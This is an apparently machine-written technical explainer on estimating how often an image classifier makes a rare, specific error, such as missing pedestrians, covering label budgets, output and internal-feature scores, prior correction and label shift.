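# Output scores and internal features for estimating rare failure rates of image classifiers

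## Estimating how often an image classifier fails in a rare way

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as "vehicle", "bicycle", "pedestrian" or "other". Developers usually report its accuracy, the fraction of test images it gets right. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some matter far more than others. A road-scene classifier can have excellent accuracy and still miss a pedestrian in one image out of a thousand, and anyone who has to approve it for use will want to know how often that happens.

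Someone might care about one particular kind of mistake and very little about the average error rate. A fatal crash in March 2018 shows why, although the labels involved came from radar and lidar (laser ranging) rather than from an image classifier. A test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and then switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" without ever classifying her as a pedestrian. The agency attributed the failure to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

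### The audit

Suppose an auditor has to check a camera-based classifier with the same four classes. (The numbers here are invented.) The pool is the 1,000,000 unlabelled images the cars have recorded since deployment. The label budget is 1,000 images, the number from the pool that the auditor can pay people to label. The rare event is a missed pedestrian, meaning the image shows a pedestrian and the classifier names another class. The event rate is the fraction of images in the deployment population on which this happens. If 2% of images show a pedestrian and the classifier misses 5% of those, the event rate is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

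An auditor may care more about the share of pedestrians missed (5%) than about the 0.001. Estimating that share also requires estimating its denominator, the number of images that show pedestrians.

The pool is only a sample of what the cars meet on the road, but at a rate of 0.001 it should hold about 1,000 events, give or take 32, so labelling all of it would give the event rate to within about 3%. The obstacle is the cost of the labels. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) sets up a similar problem, with a batch of unlabelled cases, an oracle that reveals the true label on request, and a budget far smaller than the batch. Across the paper's six datasets, the classifier's overall error rate runs from 0.44% to 18.88%. A single named confusion is only one part of that total, so it will generally be rarer.

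Some labels also need an expert. In biodiversity credit schemes, for example, specialists have to verify species records. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) look for ways to choose which of these records are worth checking.

### Inside the classifier

A modern image classifier is a neural network, a stack of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The first layer takes in the pixels, and the last produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. The outputs of the earlier layers are called internal features, and the most commonly used ones come from the penultimate layer.

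Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, write the last step as z(x) = Wφ(x) + b. Here x is the image, z(x) is the list of logits, φ(x) is the list of penultimate features, W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b holds one constant per class. Each logit is therefore a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. ViT-B/16, a widely used network, has 768 penultimate features and, on the ImageNet benchmark, 1,000 logits.

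Softmax turns the logits into positive values that sum to one. For class c it computes

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k),

where the sum runs over all classes. Take an image with logits of 4.0 for vehicle, 1.0 for bicycle, 2.5 for pedestrian and 0.5 for other. The softmax values come out at about 0.77, 0.04, 0.17 and 0.02. The classifier names "vehicle", and 0.77 is its maximum softmax probability, the usual measure of its confidence. Adding the same constant to all four logits would leave the softmax values unchanged, so a little information disappears even at this step.

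If the classifier is calibrated, the 0.17 means a 17% chance that the image shows a pedestrian. A classifier is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 17% of all images with a pedestrian value near 0.17 do show one. *Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that large, accurate networks are often poorly calibrated, and that their calibration is particularly poor for rare categories.

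One source of the mismatch is the class prior, which is how often a class appears in a population of images. Developers often collect extra examples of the classes they worry about. If 25% of the training images showed pedestrians but only 2% of the road images do, the softmax values for pedestrians will tend to be too high. An auditor who knows both frequencies can rescale the values, which is called prior correction.

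### Which events need a label

A missed pedestrian is a confusion, one class mistaken for another. The classifier's output shows the predicted class, but only a person can confirm what the image contains, so confirming each confusion requires a human label. Confirming a confident error, a wrong prediction to which the classifier assigns high probability (above 0.95, say), also requires one. Shin and Kim concentrate on confident errors because deployed systems commonly accept confident predictions automatically, so nobody reviews the mistakes.

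However, the auditor can check part of such an event automatically, by computing the predicted class and its softmax value for the whole pool and excluding every image on which the event cannot occur. For missed pedestrians, this excludes only the few images that the classifier labels "pedestrian". It can exclude many more when the event is narrower. Suppose the auditor is interested only in pedestrians classified as bicycles, and the classifier outputs "bicycle" on 50,000 of the million images. Every event must be among those 50,000 images, so the event rate there is twenty times the rate in the whole pool.

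Other events are defined by the presence of a rare class, regardless of whether the classifier is right. Poms and colleagues study categories that make up at most 0.1% of the images, such as baby strollers on the road. A better classifier would not change how often strollers appear, and a person still has to confirm each case. If "stroller" is one of the classifier's classes, its softmax value is the obvious signal to use for finding them. If it is not, no output is reserved for strollers, and the auditor has to look for some other trace of them in the logits or internal features, which may not exist.

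Finally, an event can depend on the model's output alone, such as when the classifier gives "pedestrian" a value above 0.99. The auditor then needs no labels and can count the events by running the classifier on the whole pool. This becomes difficult only when the event is so rare that even a million images may not contain one, and computing time is then the main limit. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies events of this kind, in which a language model produces one specific output with a probability between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

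### Why random sampling fails

For events that do need labels, the basic method is simple random sampling. The auditor draws n images at random, has them labelled, and divides the number of events by n. The method is unbiased, meaning that the average estimate over many repeated audits would be right, but the auditor runs only one audit, and its estimate may be wrong.

With an event rate of 0.001 and 1,000 labels, the expected number of events is one. The chance of finding none is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. The chance of finding exactly one is also about 0.37, and the chance of finding two is 0.18. So the auditor will most likely report a rate of zero, the correct rate, or double the correct rate, and cannot tell which. Even finding exactly one event is weak evidence, because the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.00003 to 0.0056, a more than two hundredfold range.

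An auditor who finds no failures in n labeled images can still put an upper bound on the failure rate. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which the probability of seeing no failures would be only 0.05. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for n = 1,000 gives p ≈ 0.003, three times the true rate in the example. The approximation 3/n is called the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that no trial patient has shown, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that the absence of a side effect from the record does not mean the drug never causes it. The bound depends more on the number of labeled images than on the classifier. An auditor who labels 100 images and finds no failures gets a bound of 0.03, however good the classifier is.

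Estimating the rate precisely takes even more labels. The standard error relative to the rate is √((1 − p)/(np)), which for small p is close to one over the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, and at a rate of 0.001 that means about 100,000 labels.

| Labels drawn at random | Expected events at rate 0.001 | Chance of finding none | Relative standard error |
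|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 316% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.37 | 100% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.05 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.00005 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 100 | practically zero | 10% |

If "within 10%" means that a 95% confidence interval should extend no more than 10% either side of the estimate, more data is needed, with (1.96/0.1)² ≈ 384 events, or roughly 384,000 labels. Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016). American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet does no worse, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, it would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock add that safety becomes harder to measure as the cars become safer. The same is true of classifiers, because halving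 the event rate doubles the number of labels needed for a given relative precision.

An auditor who reports too low a failure rate may let a real failure through, while one who reports too high a rate raises false alarms and diverts effort from checking other problems.

### What a score is for

An auditor can get around this problem by using a score to treat images differently. A score is a number assigned to each image that is higher when the event seems more likely. An output score uses only the logits, softmax values or predicted class, plus class priors if the auditor knows them. An internal-feature score uses the layers before the logits. In the example above, the 0.17 that the classifier gave "pedestrian" on an image it classified as a vehicle is an output score for missed pedestrians.

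Scores have different uses that are easily confused. One is to rank images by how likely they are to be failures, so that someone can review the top of the list or the system can withhold its predictions there. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a random event image scores higher than a random non-event image. It is 0.5 for a score that ranks no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. AUROC depends only on the order of the images, so halving every score leaves it unchanged.

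If the scores are calibrated probabilities of the event, their average over the pool also estimates the event rate, without any labels. Halving every score halves this estimate. Calibrated scores may still fail to rank the images usefully. A score of 0.001 on every image in the example is calibrated and gives the right rate, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it cannot distinguish the images with missed pedestrians from the rest.

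Label-free estimates can be badly wrong. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) studies a related problem, estimating what share of a model's training labels are wrong. Once the model had fitted the wrong labels, estimates from its predictions and feature margins were 0–6% where the true share was 8–58%. Wrong training labels are different from deployment failures, and a model that has memorized its errors is a hard case. But a classifier that is confidently wrong about some pedestrians would also lead an auditor to underestimate its failure rate.

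The third use is deciding which images to label. The auditor labels high-scoring images at a higher rate and corrects for the resulting bias, most commonly with importance sampling, which weights each result according to how likely the image was to be drawn. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that works this way. The system uses risk scores to help choose which items to label, never as labels themselves. Outdated scores usually widen the confidence interval rather than bias the estimate. A score that is useless for label-free estimation can therefore still work well for choosing which images to label.

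A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a score will help much either. One score might rank half of the events above every other image and scatter the rest at random, while another spreads all the events evenly over the top half of the pool. Both would have an AUROC of 0.75. With the first score, the 500 highest-scoring images are all events, but with the second, the auditor can at best discard the bottom half of the pool, which only doubles the event rate among the remaining images.

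A strong ranking can make the estimate less precise than simple random sampling if the auditor relies on it too heavily. Suppose 95% of the events fall in the top-scoring 5% of the pool, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.95, and the auditor spends 99% of the labels there. Each event found among the other images must then count as 95 events, and the variance of the estimate is nearly five times that of simple random sampling. The increase comes from the few events with low scores, which are likely to be confident errors if the ranking uses an output score.

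A score that works well for detecting one kind of event may work poorly for another. Researchers have built many internal-feature scores to recognise images unlike anything in the training data. Shin and Kim report that these scores are consistently worse than the maximum softmax probability at finding misclassified images of familiar kinds.

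## Scores computed from the classifier's outputs and known class priors

Most output scores measure how unsure the classifier is about its prediction. They require one pass through the network per image, so the auditor can compute them for the whole pool. Four are in common use. In the table, z_c is the logit for class c and p_c is its softmax value. Image A is the earlier example, with softmax values of 0.77 for vehicle, 0.04 for bicycle, 0.17 for pedestrian and 0.02 for other. Image B has logits of 3.0, 2.9, −1.5 and −1.5, which give softmax values of 0.52, 0.47, 0.006 and 0.006.

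| Score | Formula | Suggests an error when | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max_c p_c | low | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Margin | largest p_c minus second largest | low | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | −Σ_c p_c log p_c | high | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Energy | −log Σ_c exp(z_c) | high | −4.26 | −3.66 |

The margin compares only the top two classes, whereas entropy depends on how the probability is spread over all of them. With four classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log 4 ≈ 1.39, when all four are equally likely. Only energy depends on the overall level of the logits, so adding 1 to every logit lowers the energy by 1 and leaves the other three scores unchanged. Shin and Kim also compare the largest logit and two other functions of the softmax values, Doctor (built from the sum of their squares) and GEN (a generalised entropy).

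These scores suit a system that decides whether to accept a prediction or pass the image to a person, as in *ShiftGuard* (2026). They are less useful for auditing one particular failure, such as missed pedestrians. The classifier predicts "vehicle" for both images in the table, and all four scores rank B as the more likely error. But the classifier's uncertainty about B is between a vehicle and a bicycle. If the softmax values are right, the chance that B shows a missed pedestrian is 0.006, compared with 0.17 for A.

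### A score for one confusion

The auditor can do better by asking the classifier's outputs about the event itself. For the event "class a called b", the score is

s(x) = p(a | x) if the classifier names b, and 0 otherwise.

The event-specific score for missed pedestrians is the probability that the classifier gives to the pedestrian class when it predicts another class. For errors of any kind, the score is one minus the probability of the predicted class, so the maximum softmax probability is also an event-specific score.

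If the probabilities are calibrated, the average of s(x) over the images classified as b is the fraction of them that actually show a. *Active Bayesian Assessment for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) calls this fraction a confusion probability and estimates it from labelled images for each pair of true and predicted classes. The score s(x) is more useful for choosing images because it also varies among the images classified as b.

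The score then depends entirely on p(a | x), which the classifier's developers may never have examined, since a was not the predicted class. This probability will usually be wrong if the class frequencies have changed since training.

### Correcting for class priors

Let τ_c be the prior of class c in the training data and π_c its prior in deployment. Under label shift, class frequencies change but the images within each class keep the same distribution, so the probability of seeing image x given class c is the same in both populations. Bayes' rule gives two expressions for it:

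p_train(x | c) = p_train(c | x) · p_train(x) / τ_c

p_deploy(x | c) = p_deploy(c | x) · p_deploy(x) / π_c

Setting them equal and solving for the deployment probability of the class gives

p_deploy(c | x) = (π_c / τ_c) · p_train(c | x) · p_train(x) / p_deploy(x).

The last ratio is unknown, but it is the same for every class, and the probabilities must sum to one. Dividing by the total removes it:

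p_deploy(c | x) = (π_c / τ_c) p_train(c | x) / Σ_k (π_k / τ_k) p_train(k | x).

The auditor multiplies each softmax value by the ratio of the new prior to the old one and rescales the results. People usually credit the method to *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002), but that paper describes the formula as well known. Its own contribution was a way to apply the formula when the new priors are unknown. In a later talk, *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning* (2022), Saerens and Decaestecker say the work began with a remote sensing problem. They were classifying image pixels by land cover, and the share of forest or farmland varies a great deal from one image to the next.

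Take a classifier with two classes, trained on equal numbers of each, that gives the rare class a value of 0.95. If that class has a deployment prior of 0.001, the corrected value is

(0.001/0.5 × 0.95) / (0.001/0.5 × 0.95 + 0.999/0.5 × 0.05) = 0.0019 / 0.1018 ≈ 0.019.

When the prior falls from 0.5 to 0.001, a detection with an output of 0.95 is wrong about 98 times in 100. An output of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 in favour, and the change in prior divides those odds by 999. An output of 0.999 gives a corrected probability of one half, and an output of 0.9999 gives 0.91. Small differences between outputs near 1 therefore change the corrected probability a lot, though they hardly matter on a balanced test set.

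Suppose the training set had four classes, with 25% of the images in each, and that road images are 70% vehicles, 3% bicycles, 2% pedestrians and 25% other. The multipliers are 2.8, 0.12, 0.08 and 1. On image A, the pedestrian value falls from 0.17 to 0.006.

With two classes, the correction can't change the order of the images, because it applies the same increasing function to every score. Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) use this point in *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* to argue against the idea that prior correction improves a detector. At a fixed recall (the fraction of true cases that the detector finds), it only moves the threshold. With more classes, the order can change. For example, one image might score 0.17 for pedestrian and 0.83 for vehicle, and another 0.10 for pedestrian and 0.90 for bicycle. After correction, the pedestrian score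 is 0.006 for the first image and 0.07 for the second, because bicycles are also rare on the road, while vehicles are far more common. An auditor looking for missed pedestrians should therefore label the second image first, even though its raw softmax score for pedestrian is lower.

The correction belongs in the auditor's score, not in the definition of the event, because the event depends on what the deployed classifier predicts, whatever priors it has built in. Building the correction into the classifier changes its predictions. Saerens and colleagues found that this raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% on artificial data where a class's share had fallen from 50% to 10%. But a classifier corrected towards a low pedestrian prior needs more evidence before it predicts a pedestrian, so it will tend to miss more pedestrians even as its accuracy improves.

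### Summing the probabilities

The label-free estimate of the event rate is the average of the corrected scores over the N images of the pool:

estimated rate = (1/N) Σ_i s(x_i).

*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) sets out the two-class version, which the open-source library NannyML implements. The expected number of false negatives is the sum of the positive-class probabilities over all cases below the decision threshold. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that averaging perfectly calibrated probabilities gives the exact share of a class. The proof groups the images by score. If exactly 17% of the images with a score of 0.17 are positive, the sum of their scores equals the number of positives among them, and the same holds for every other group.

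To get the classifier's accuracy as well, Moreo's proof uses separate calibrations for the images predicted positive and those predicted negative. Estimating how often one class is mistaken for another also requires a separate calibration for each predicted class. Suppose 1,000 images each have a pedestrian value of 0.17 and 170 of them show pedestrians, so the value is calibrated overall. The classifier labels 800 of these images "vehicle", of which 80 show pedestrians, and the other 200 "bicycle", of which 90 show pedestrians. Summing the values over the 200 "bicycle" images gives an estimate of 34 pedestrians mistaken for bicycles, when there are 90.

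The usual ways of calibrating a network don't guarantee calibration of this kind. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) distinguishes complete calibration, in which the probabilities of all classes are right, from confidence calibration, which concerns only the top class. When a classifier confuses one class with another, the true class is not the top class, so confidence calibration doesn't constrain its probability. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a single number chosen on labelled data. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) reports that on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, the average predictions after temperature scaling still differed systematically from the true class proportions, even on held-out images from the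 same population. This is the relevant error for an auditor who averages the predictions.

The proposed remedy is to add a constant to each class's logit as well. Fitting these constants by maximum likelihood makes the average prediction for each class match its frequency in the labelled data. The total number of pedestrians is then right for that data, but the number called bicycles may still be wrong, as in the example of the 1,000 images. Prior correction also adds a constant, log(π_c / τ_c), to each logit, so a bias in one logit has the same effect as a wrong prior. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) warns that correcting the priors is not enough, because the estimated probabilities are miscalibrated before any shift occurs. It suggests first using part of the labelled data to learn better probabilities.

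The error of the estimate is exactly the average error of the scores, so even a small average error matters when the event is rare. If the true rate is 0.001 and the scores are too high by 0.001 on average, the estimate is 0.002, twice the true rate. For an event with a rate of 0.2, the same average error would give 0.201, which is only 0.5% too high. An average error of 0.01, which still looks small on a calibration plot, would make the rare event appear eleven times as common as it is.

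Prior correction reduces the scores for a rare class and their absolute errors, but not their relative errors. In the two-class case, it multiplies the odds by a constant. If a classifier's odds for the rare class are twice what they should be, the corrected odds are too, and the estimated rate is still about twice the true rate.

The auditor could first check the calibration on deployment images by labelling a random sample and comparing the number of events with the sum of the scores. When the individual scores are small, measuring the average gap to within 0.0001, a tenth of the event rate, takes about 100,000 labels. Simple random sampling needs as many to estimate the event rate to the same precision without any scores.

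### Multiplying the prior by a miss rate

The other way to get a rate without deployment labels doesn't use the classifier's probabilities at all. The rate of "a called b" is the prior of a times the fraction of a images that the classifier calls b:

rate = P(true class is a) × P(classifier names b | true class is a).

The auditor takes the prior from somewhere else and measures the fraction on labelled examples of the class, such as the developers' test set.

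Suppose pedestrians appear in one in 1,000 deployment images, fewer than in the running example. The classifier misses 20 of the 500 pedestrian images in the test set, so the miss rate is 0.04 and the estimated event rate is 0.001 × 0.04 = 0.00004, or one image in 25,000. The relative standard error of the miss rate is √((1 − 0.04)/20) ≈ 22%, and the event rate has the same relative error if the prior is exact. Simple random sampling would need 1/(0.00004 × 0.22²), or about 520,000 labels, to reach that relative error.

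The apparent thousandfold saving in labels comes entirely from already having the 500 pedestrians. Finding that many by labelling random deployment images would take about 500,000 labels. Most of the saving therefore depends on the assumption that the classifier misses pedestrians as often in deployment as in the test set.

The assumption holds under label shift, where class frequencies change but the images within each class keep the same distribution. As Moreo notes, any fixed function of those images, including the predicted class, then also keeps its distribution within each class. The miss rate for pedestrians therefore stays the same even when pedestrians become far more or less common. The confusion matrix is the full table of such rates, with one column for each true class.

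The same approach works for events that can occur in more than one class. To estimate the rate of confident errors, the auditor would measure the rate within each class and average the results, weighted by the deployment priors. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) does the equivalent for accuracy by reweighting the test cases. If the proportion of positive cases is τ in the test set and π in deployment, each positive case gets a weight of π/τ and each negative case a weight of (1 − π)/(1 − τ).

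Unlike a sum of probabilities, the miss rate is not affected by miscalibration. If the classifier gives a pedestrian image a pedestrian probability of 0.0001 and calls it a vehicle, the image adds almost nothing to the sum but still counts as one of the 20 misses. However, the miss rate is a single number for the whole class, so the auditor can't use it to choose which deployment images to label. Estimates for specific confusions are also less precise because they are based on fewer examples. If only 3 of the 20 misses were called bicycles, the relative error for that confusion would be about 58%.

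### Where the priors come from

Both estimates need the deployment prior, and for a rare event both are almost proportional to it, so a prior twice the true value makes the estimated rate about twice too high. If the prior has a relative error of 20%, the 22% in the example becomes about 30%. When the prior is known only within limits, the auditor can report a range. For example, a pedestrian prior between 0.0005 and 0.002 with a 4% miss rate gives an event rate between 0.00002 and 0.00008. Flores and colleagues similarly average the performance of medical classifiers over the plausible range of prevalences.

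An outside source, such as a disease registry or a traffic count, can supply the prior if it defines the classes in the same way as the image labels. A traffic survey may count a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist when the images are labelled "pedestrian". Unlabelled images are unlikely to reveal such a mismatch. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026), the labelling standard for one patient group could not represent one of the classes. The prior-estimation and detection procedures tested there missed this, and the correction had to come from the group's documentation.

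The auditor can also label a random sample to estimate the prior. This makes sense when the class is common but the failure is rare. In the running example, estimating the 2% share of pedestrian images to within 10% takes about 4,900 labels, compared with 100,000 for the event rate. The auditor would still have to estimate the miss rate from the test set.

The training prior also matters. It is the frequency with which the network saw each class during training, after any resampling. The auditor of a purchased classifier may not know it. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the average prediction on a validation set is a better substitute than the raw class frequencies. In *Neural Prior Estimation*, Yavari and Moallem (2026) train a small extra module to learn the class frequencies from the network's internal features. The module recovers the overall order of the classes by frequency but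 tends to overestimate the frequencies of classes whose features are widely scattered. Yavari and Moallem present its output as a surrogate for the prior, not an exact estimate.

### Estimating unknown priors from the pool

Several methods estimate the deployment priors from the classifier's outputs on unlabelled images. The oldest starts from the confusion matrix. With two classes, if q is the fraction of the pool that the classifier calls positive, t its true positive rate and f its false positive rate, then q = πt + (1 − π)f, and so

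π = (q − f) / (t − f).

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that this calculation works under label shift because the true and false positive rates, t and f, stay the same. With more than two classes, it requires inverting the confusion matrix.

The prior can be estimated as (q − f)/(t − f), where q is the fraction of the pool that the classifier calls positive, t is its true positive rate and f is its false positive rate. For a rare class, q and f are nearly equal, so a small error in f can cause a large relative error in the estimate. Suppose the true prior is 0.001, t is 0.96 and f is 0.01. The classifier then calls 0.01095 of the pool positive, and about nine in ten of those calls are false. If the developers measured f on 5,000 negative images, its standard error is about 0.0014, which gives the estimated prior a standard error of about 0.0015, larger than the prior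 itself. If they measured f as 0.012 instead of 0.01, the estimated prior would be about −0.001.

Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, report that negative estimates of class priors are common in practice. In their example, the classifier is right 80% of the time on both classes and assigns every test image to the first class, so the formula gives priors of 4/3 and −1/3. To avoid this, they search for the valid set of priors that makes the observed predictions most likely. The search beat existing methods in most of their experiments on image datasets. However, it can't supply missing information, and where the formula gives a rare class a negative prior, the search may well return zero, which makes the estimated event rate (the prior times the miss rate) zero too.

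Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the softmax values, based on expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for estimation with missing data. It starts from the training priors, corrects the probabilities of every image with them, and takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new priors. It then repeats both steps until the priors stop changing. They tested it on small neural networks trained on balanced data:

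| Test data | True frequency | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| Artificial data | 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| Diabetes | 20% | 24.8% | 31.3% |
| Breast cancer | 20% | 18.0% | 26.2% |
| Liver disorders | 20% | 24.6% | 21.5% |

EM usually came closer, but on the artificial data both methods gave estimates too close to the training set's 50%. An error of a few percentage points is tolerable when the true rate is 10% or 20%, but it makes the estimate useless when the true rate is 0.1%. Modern networks are far better classifiers, and calibrating them first helps EM considerably. However, EM still averages probabilities over the pool, as the direct sum does, so the same calibration errors can affect it.

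Zhang and colleagues try to depend less on calibration. Their method accepts the predicted class for the most confident images and uses the class counts as a first estimate of the priors. It then works through the remaining images from most to least confident, correcting each prediction with the current priors, adding the corrected top class to the count and updating the priors. It needs only the top class to be right after correction, and it outperformed EM on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. But it assumes that confident predictions are almost never wrong, which is what an auditor of confident errors wants to test. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) adapts EM to images that arrive one at a time and adds a prior distribution over the class frequencies. For a very rare class, the result may depend heavily on that distribution.

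Other methods estimate error rates directly. *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) uses LEAP, which first estimates the class priors and then solves a system of linear equations for every cell of the table of true against predicted classes. One of those cells is the rate of "a called b". This automates multiplying a prior by a miss rate, so errors in either carry over to the result.

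### When label shift fails

Label shift is a strong assumption for road images. Suppose most of the 500 test pedestrians appeared in daylight, while 30% of deployed pedestrians appear at night, when the classifier misses 20% of them instead of 4%. The overall miss rate is then 8.8%, and the true event rate is 0.000088, not the estimated 0.00004. The 22% standard error covers only the chance variation among the test images, so it doesn't include this error.

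Class frequencies can also change under covariate shift, which Moreo defines as a change in the mix of images that leaves the probability of each class given the image unchanged. Probabilities that were calibrated in training then stay calibrated, so averaging them uncorrected gives the right class shares, and prior correction would introduce an error. Moreo associates label shift with problems where the class causes what we observe, as a disease causes symptoms. A pedestrian causes the pixels in much the same sense, but new streets, weather and cameras can change how pedestrians look as well as how many there are. In that case, neither the label shift assumption nor the covariate shift assumption holds.

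Much of the evidence for these methods comes from experiments designed to have label shift. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) notes that most reports on the confusion-matrix method refer to such controlled settings, and that poor results elsewhere are unsurprising. Its successor, *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017), offers a partial check. Under label shift, every classifier that carries some information about the class should lead to the same estimated prior, so clearly different estimates suggest that the label shift assumption is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the assumption holds, since the classifiers may all do poorly on pedestrians at night.

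*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examines 30 medical image classification tasks and finds that a change in prevalence disrupts calibration, decision thresholds and reported performance. In its example, the positive share drops from 50% to 10% while the classifier still correctly identifies 80% of positive cases and 90% of negative ones, but its Matthews correlation, a summary of the whole confusion matrix, falls from 0.70 to 0.56. The paper proposes a workflow that begins by estimating the deployment prevalences and then recalibrates the classifier.

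Pinelo and colleagues compared predictions made at a deployment prior with results from operation. Their classifier looks for internal ocean waves in satellite radar images, and experts review its detections. The older version was trained on equal numbers of images with and without waves, but in operation only about one image in twenty has them. Its precision, the fraction of its detections that are correct, was 0.794 on balanced data and 0.192 in operation. Applying Bayes' rule to the balanced figures gives an expected operational precision of about 0.17, so the change of prior explains nearly all of the drop.

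The new version, however, had worse results after deployment. On a sealed test set with a 5% share of waves, its precision was 0.927 and it found 82.7% of the waves. Among 41,906 images that experts reviewed after deployment, its precision was 0.794 and it found only 66.9%. The miss rate rose from 17% to 33%, and the AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.933. Label shift alone should change neither the miss rate nor the AUROC. Some of the difference may come from selection, because the reviewed images were not a random sample and images that the model scores highly are more likely to be reviewed. But if the figures are representative, multiplying the correct prior by the test-set miss rate would have given about half the true rate of missed waves.

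An auditor can test the miss rate directly by labeling deployment images, but the test is weak when the label budget is small. In the running example, 1,000 randomly chosen images would include about 20 pedestrians, of whom the classifier should miss one. Four or more misses among 20 would be good evidence that the miss rate had risen above 5%, since a 5% miss rate would produce that many less than 2% of the time. But if the miss rate had doubled to 10%, the auditor would see four or more misses only 13% of the time.

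## Scores computed from the classifier's internal features

If a classifier assigns a probability of 0.999 to "vehicle" for an image of a pedestrian, every output score will rank the image among the least likely failures. The auditor can still look for signs of the mistake in the earlier layers. ResNet-18, a small and widely used network, has 512 penultimate features, and storing them for a million images takes about 2 gigabytes. The auditor needs access to the classifier's internal features, which a vendor may refuse to give.

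Most internal-feature scores compare an image with the training images and need no examples of the event. The others learn from labelled events.

| Score | What it measures | Fitted on | Needs labelled events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance to the nearest class mean | Training images | No |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Distance to the k-th closest training image | Training images | No |
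| Trust Score | Distance to the nearest other class, relative to the predicted class | Training images | No |
| Surprise adequacy | How unusual the activations are for the predicted class | Training images | No |
| Commonality score | How often training images of the class activated the same neurons | Training images | No |
| Linear probe | Probability of the event | Labelled events and non-events | Yes |
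| Sparse autoencoder features | Strength of recurring visual patterns | Unlabelled images | Only to choose features |
| Failure clusters | Membership of a group with many failures | Labelled images and their predictions | Yes |

### Distance to the class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a score for recognising images unlike the training data. They average the features of the training images in each class to get a class mean μ_c, and compute one covariance matrix Σ for the spread of the features around their class means. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an image to class c is

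M_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

and the score is the smallest M_c(x) over all classes. The matrix Σ⁻¹ measures each difference against the usual spread in that direction, so a large difference counts for little where the features always vary a lot.

Lee and colleagues justify the score by a link to softmax. If the features of every class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, with

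log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = ½ (M_b(x) − M_a(x)) + log(τ_a / τ_b).

The probabilities depend on the difference between the distances to the two class means, while the Mahalanobis score depends on the smaller distance. For example, a classifier might have two uncorrelated features, with variances 1 and 9, and two equally common classes. The vehicle mean is (0, 0) and the pedestrian mean is (4, 0).

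| | Features | Distance to vehicle | Distance to pedestrian | Pedestrian probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image C | (1.8, 0) | 3.24 | 4.84 | 0.31 |
| Image D | (0, 9) | 9 | 25 | 0.0003 |

The classifier labels both images as vehicles. C is about 900 times more likely than D to show a missed pedestrian, but the distance score ranks D as more suspicious because D's second feature lies three standard deviations from both class means. This adds 9 to D's distance from each mean and cancels out of the probability.

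Distance therefore measures unfamiliarity, not the probability of the event. A snow-covered car may look unlike any vehicle in the training set but is still a vehicle. A pedestrian image whose features lie close to the vehicle mean gets a low distance, and the classifier will usually be confident about it. Errors may well be more common among unfamiliar images, but the auditor has to check this for each event.

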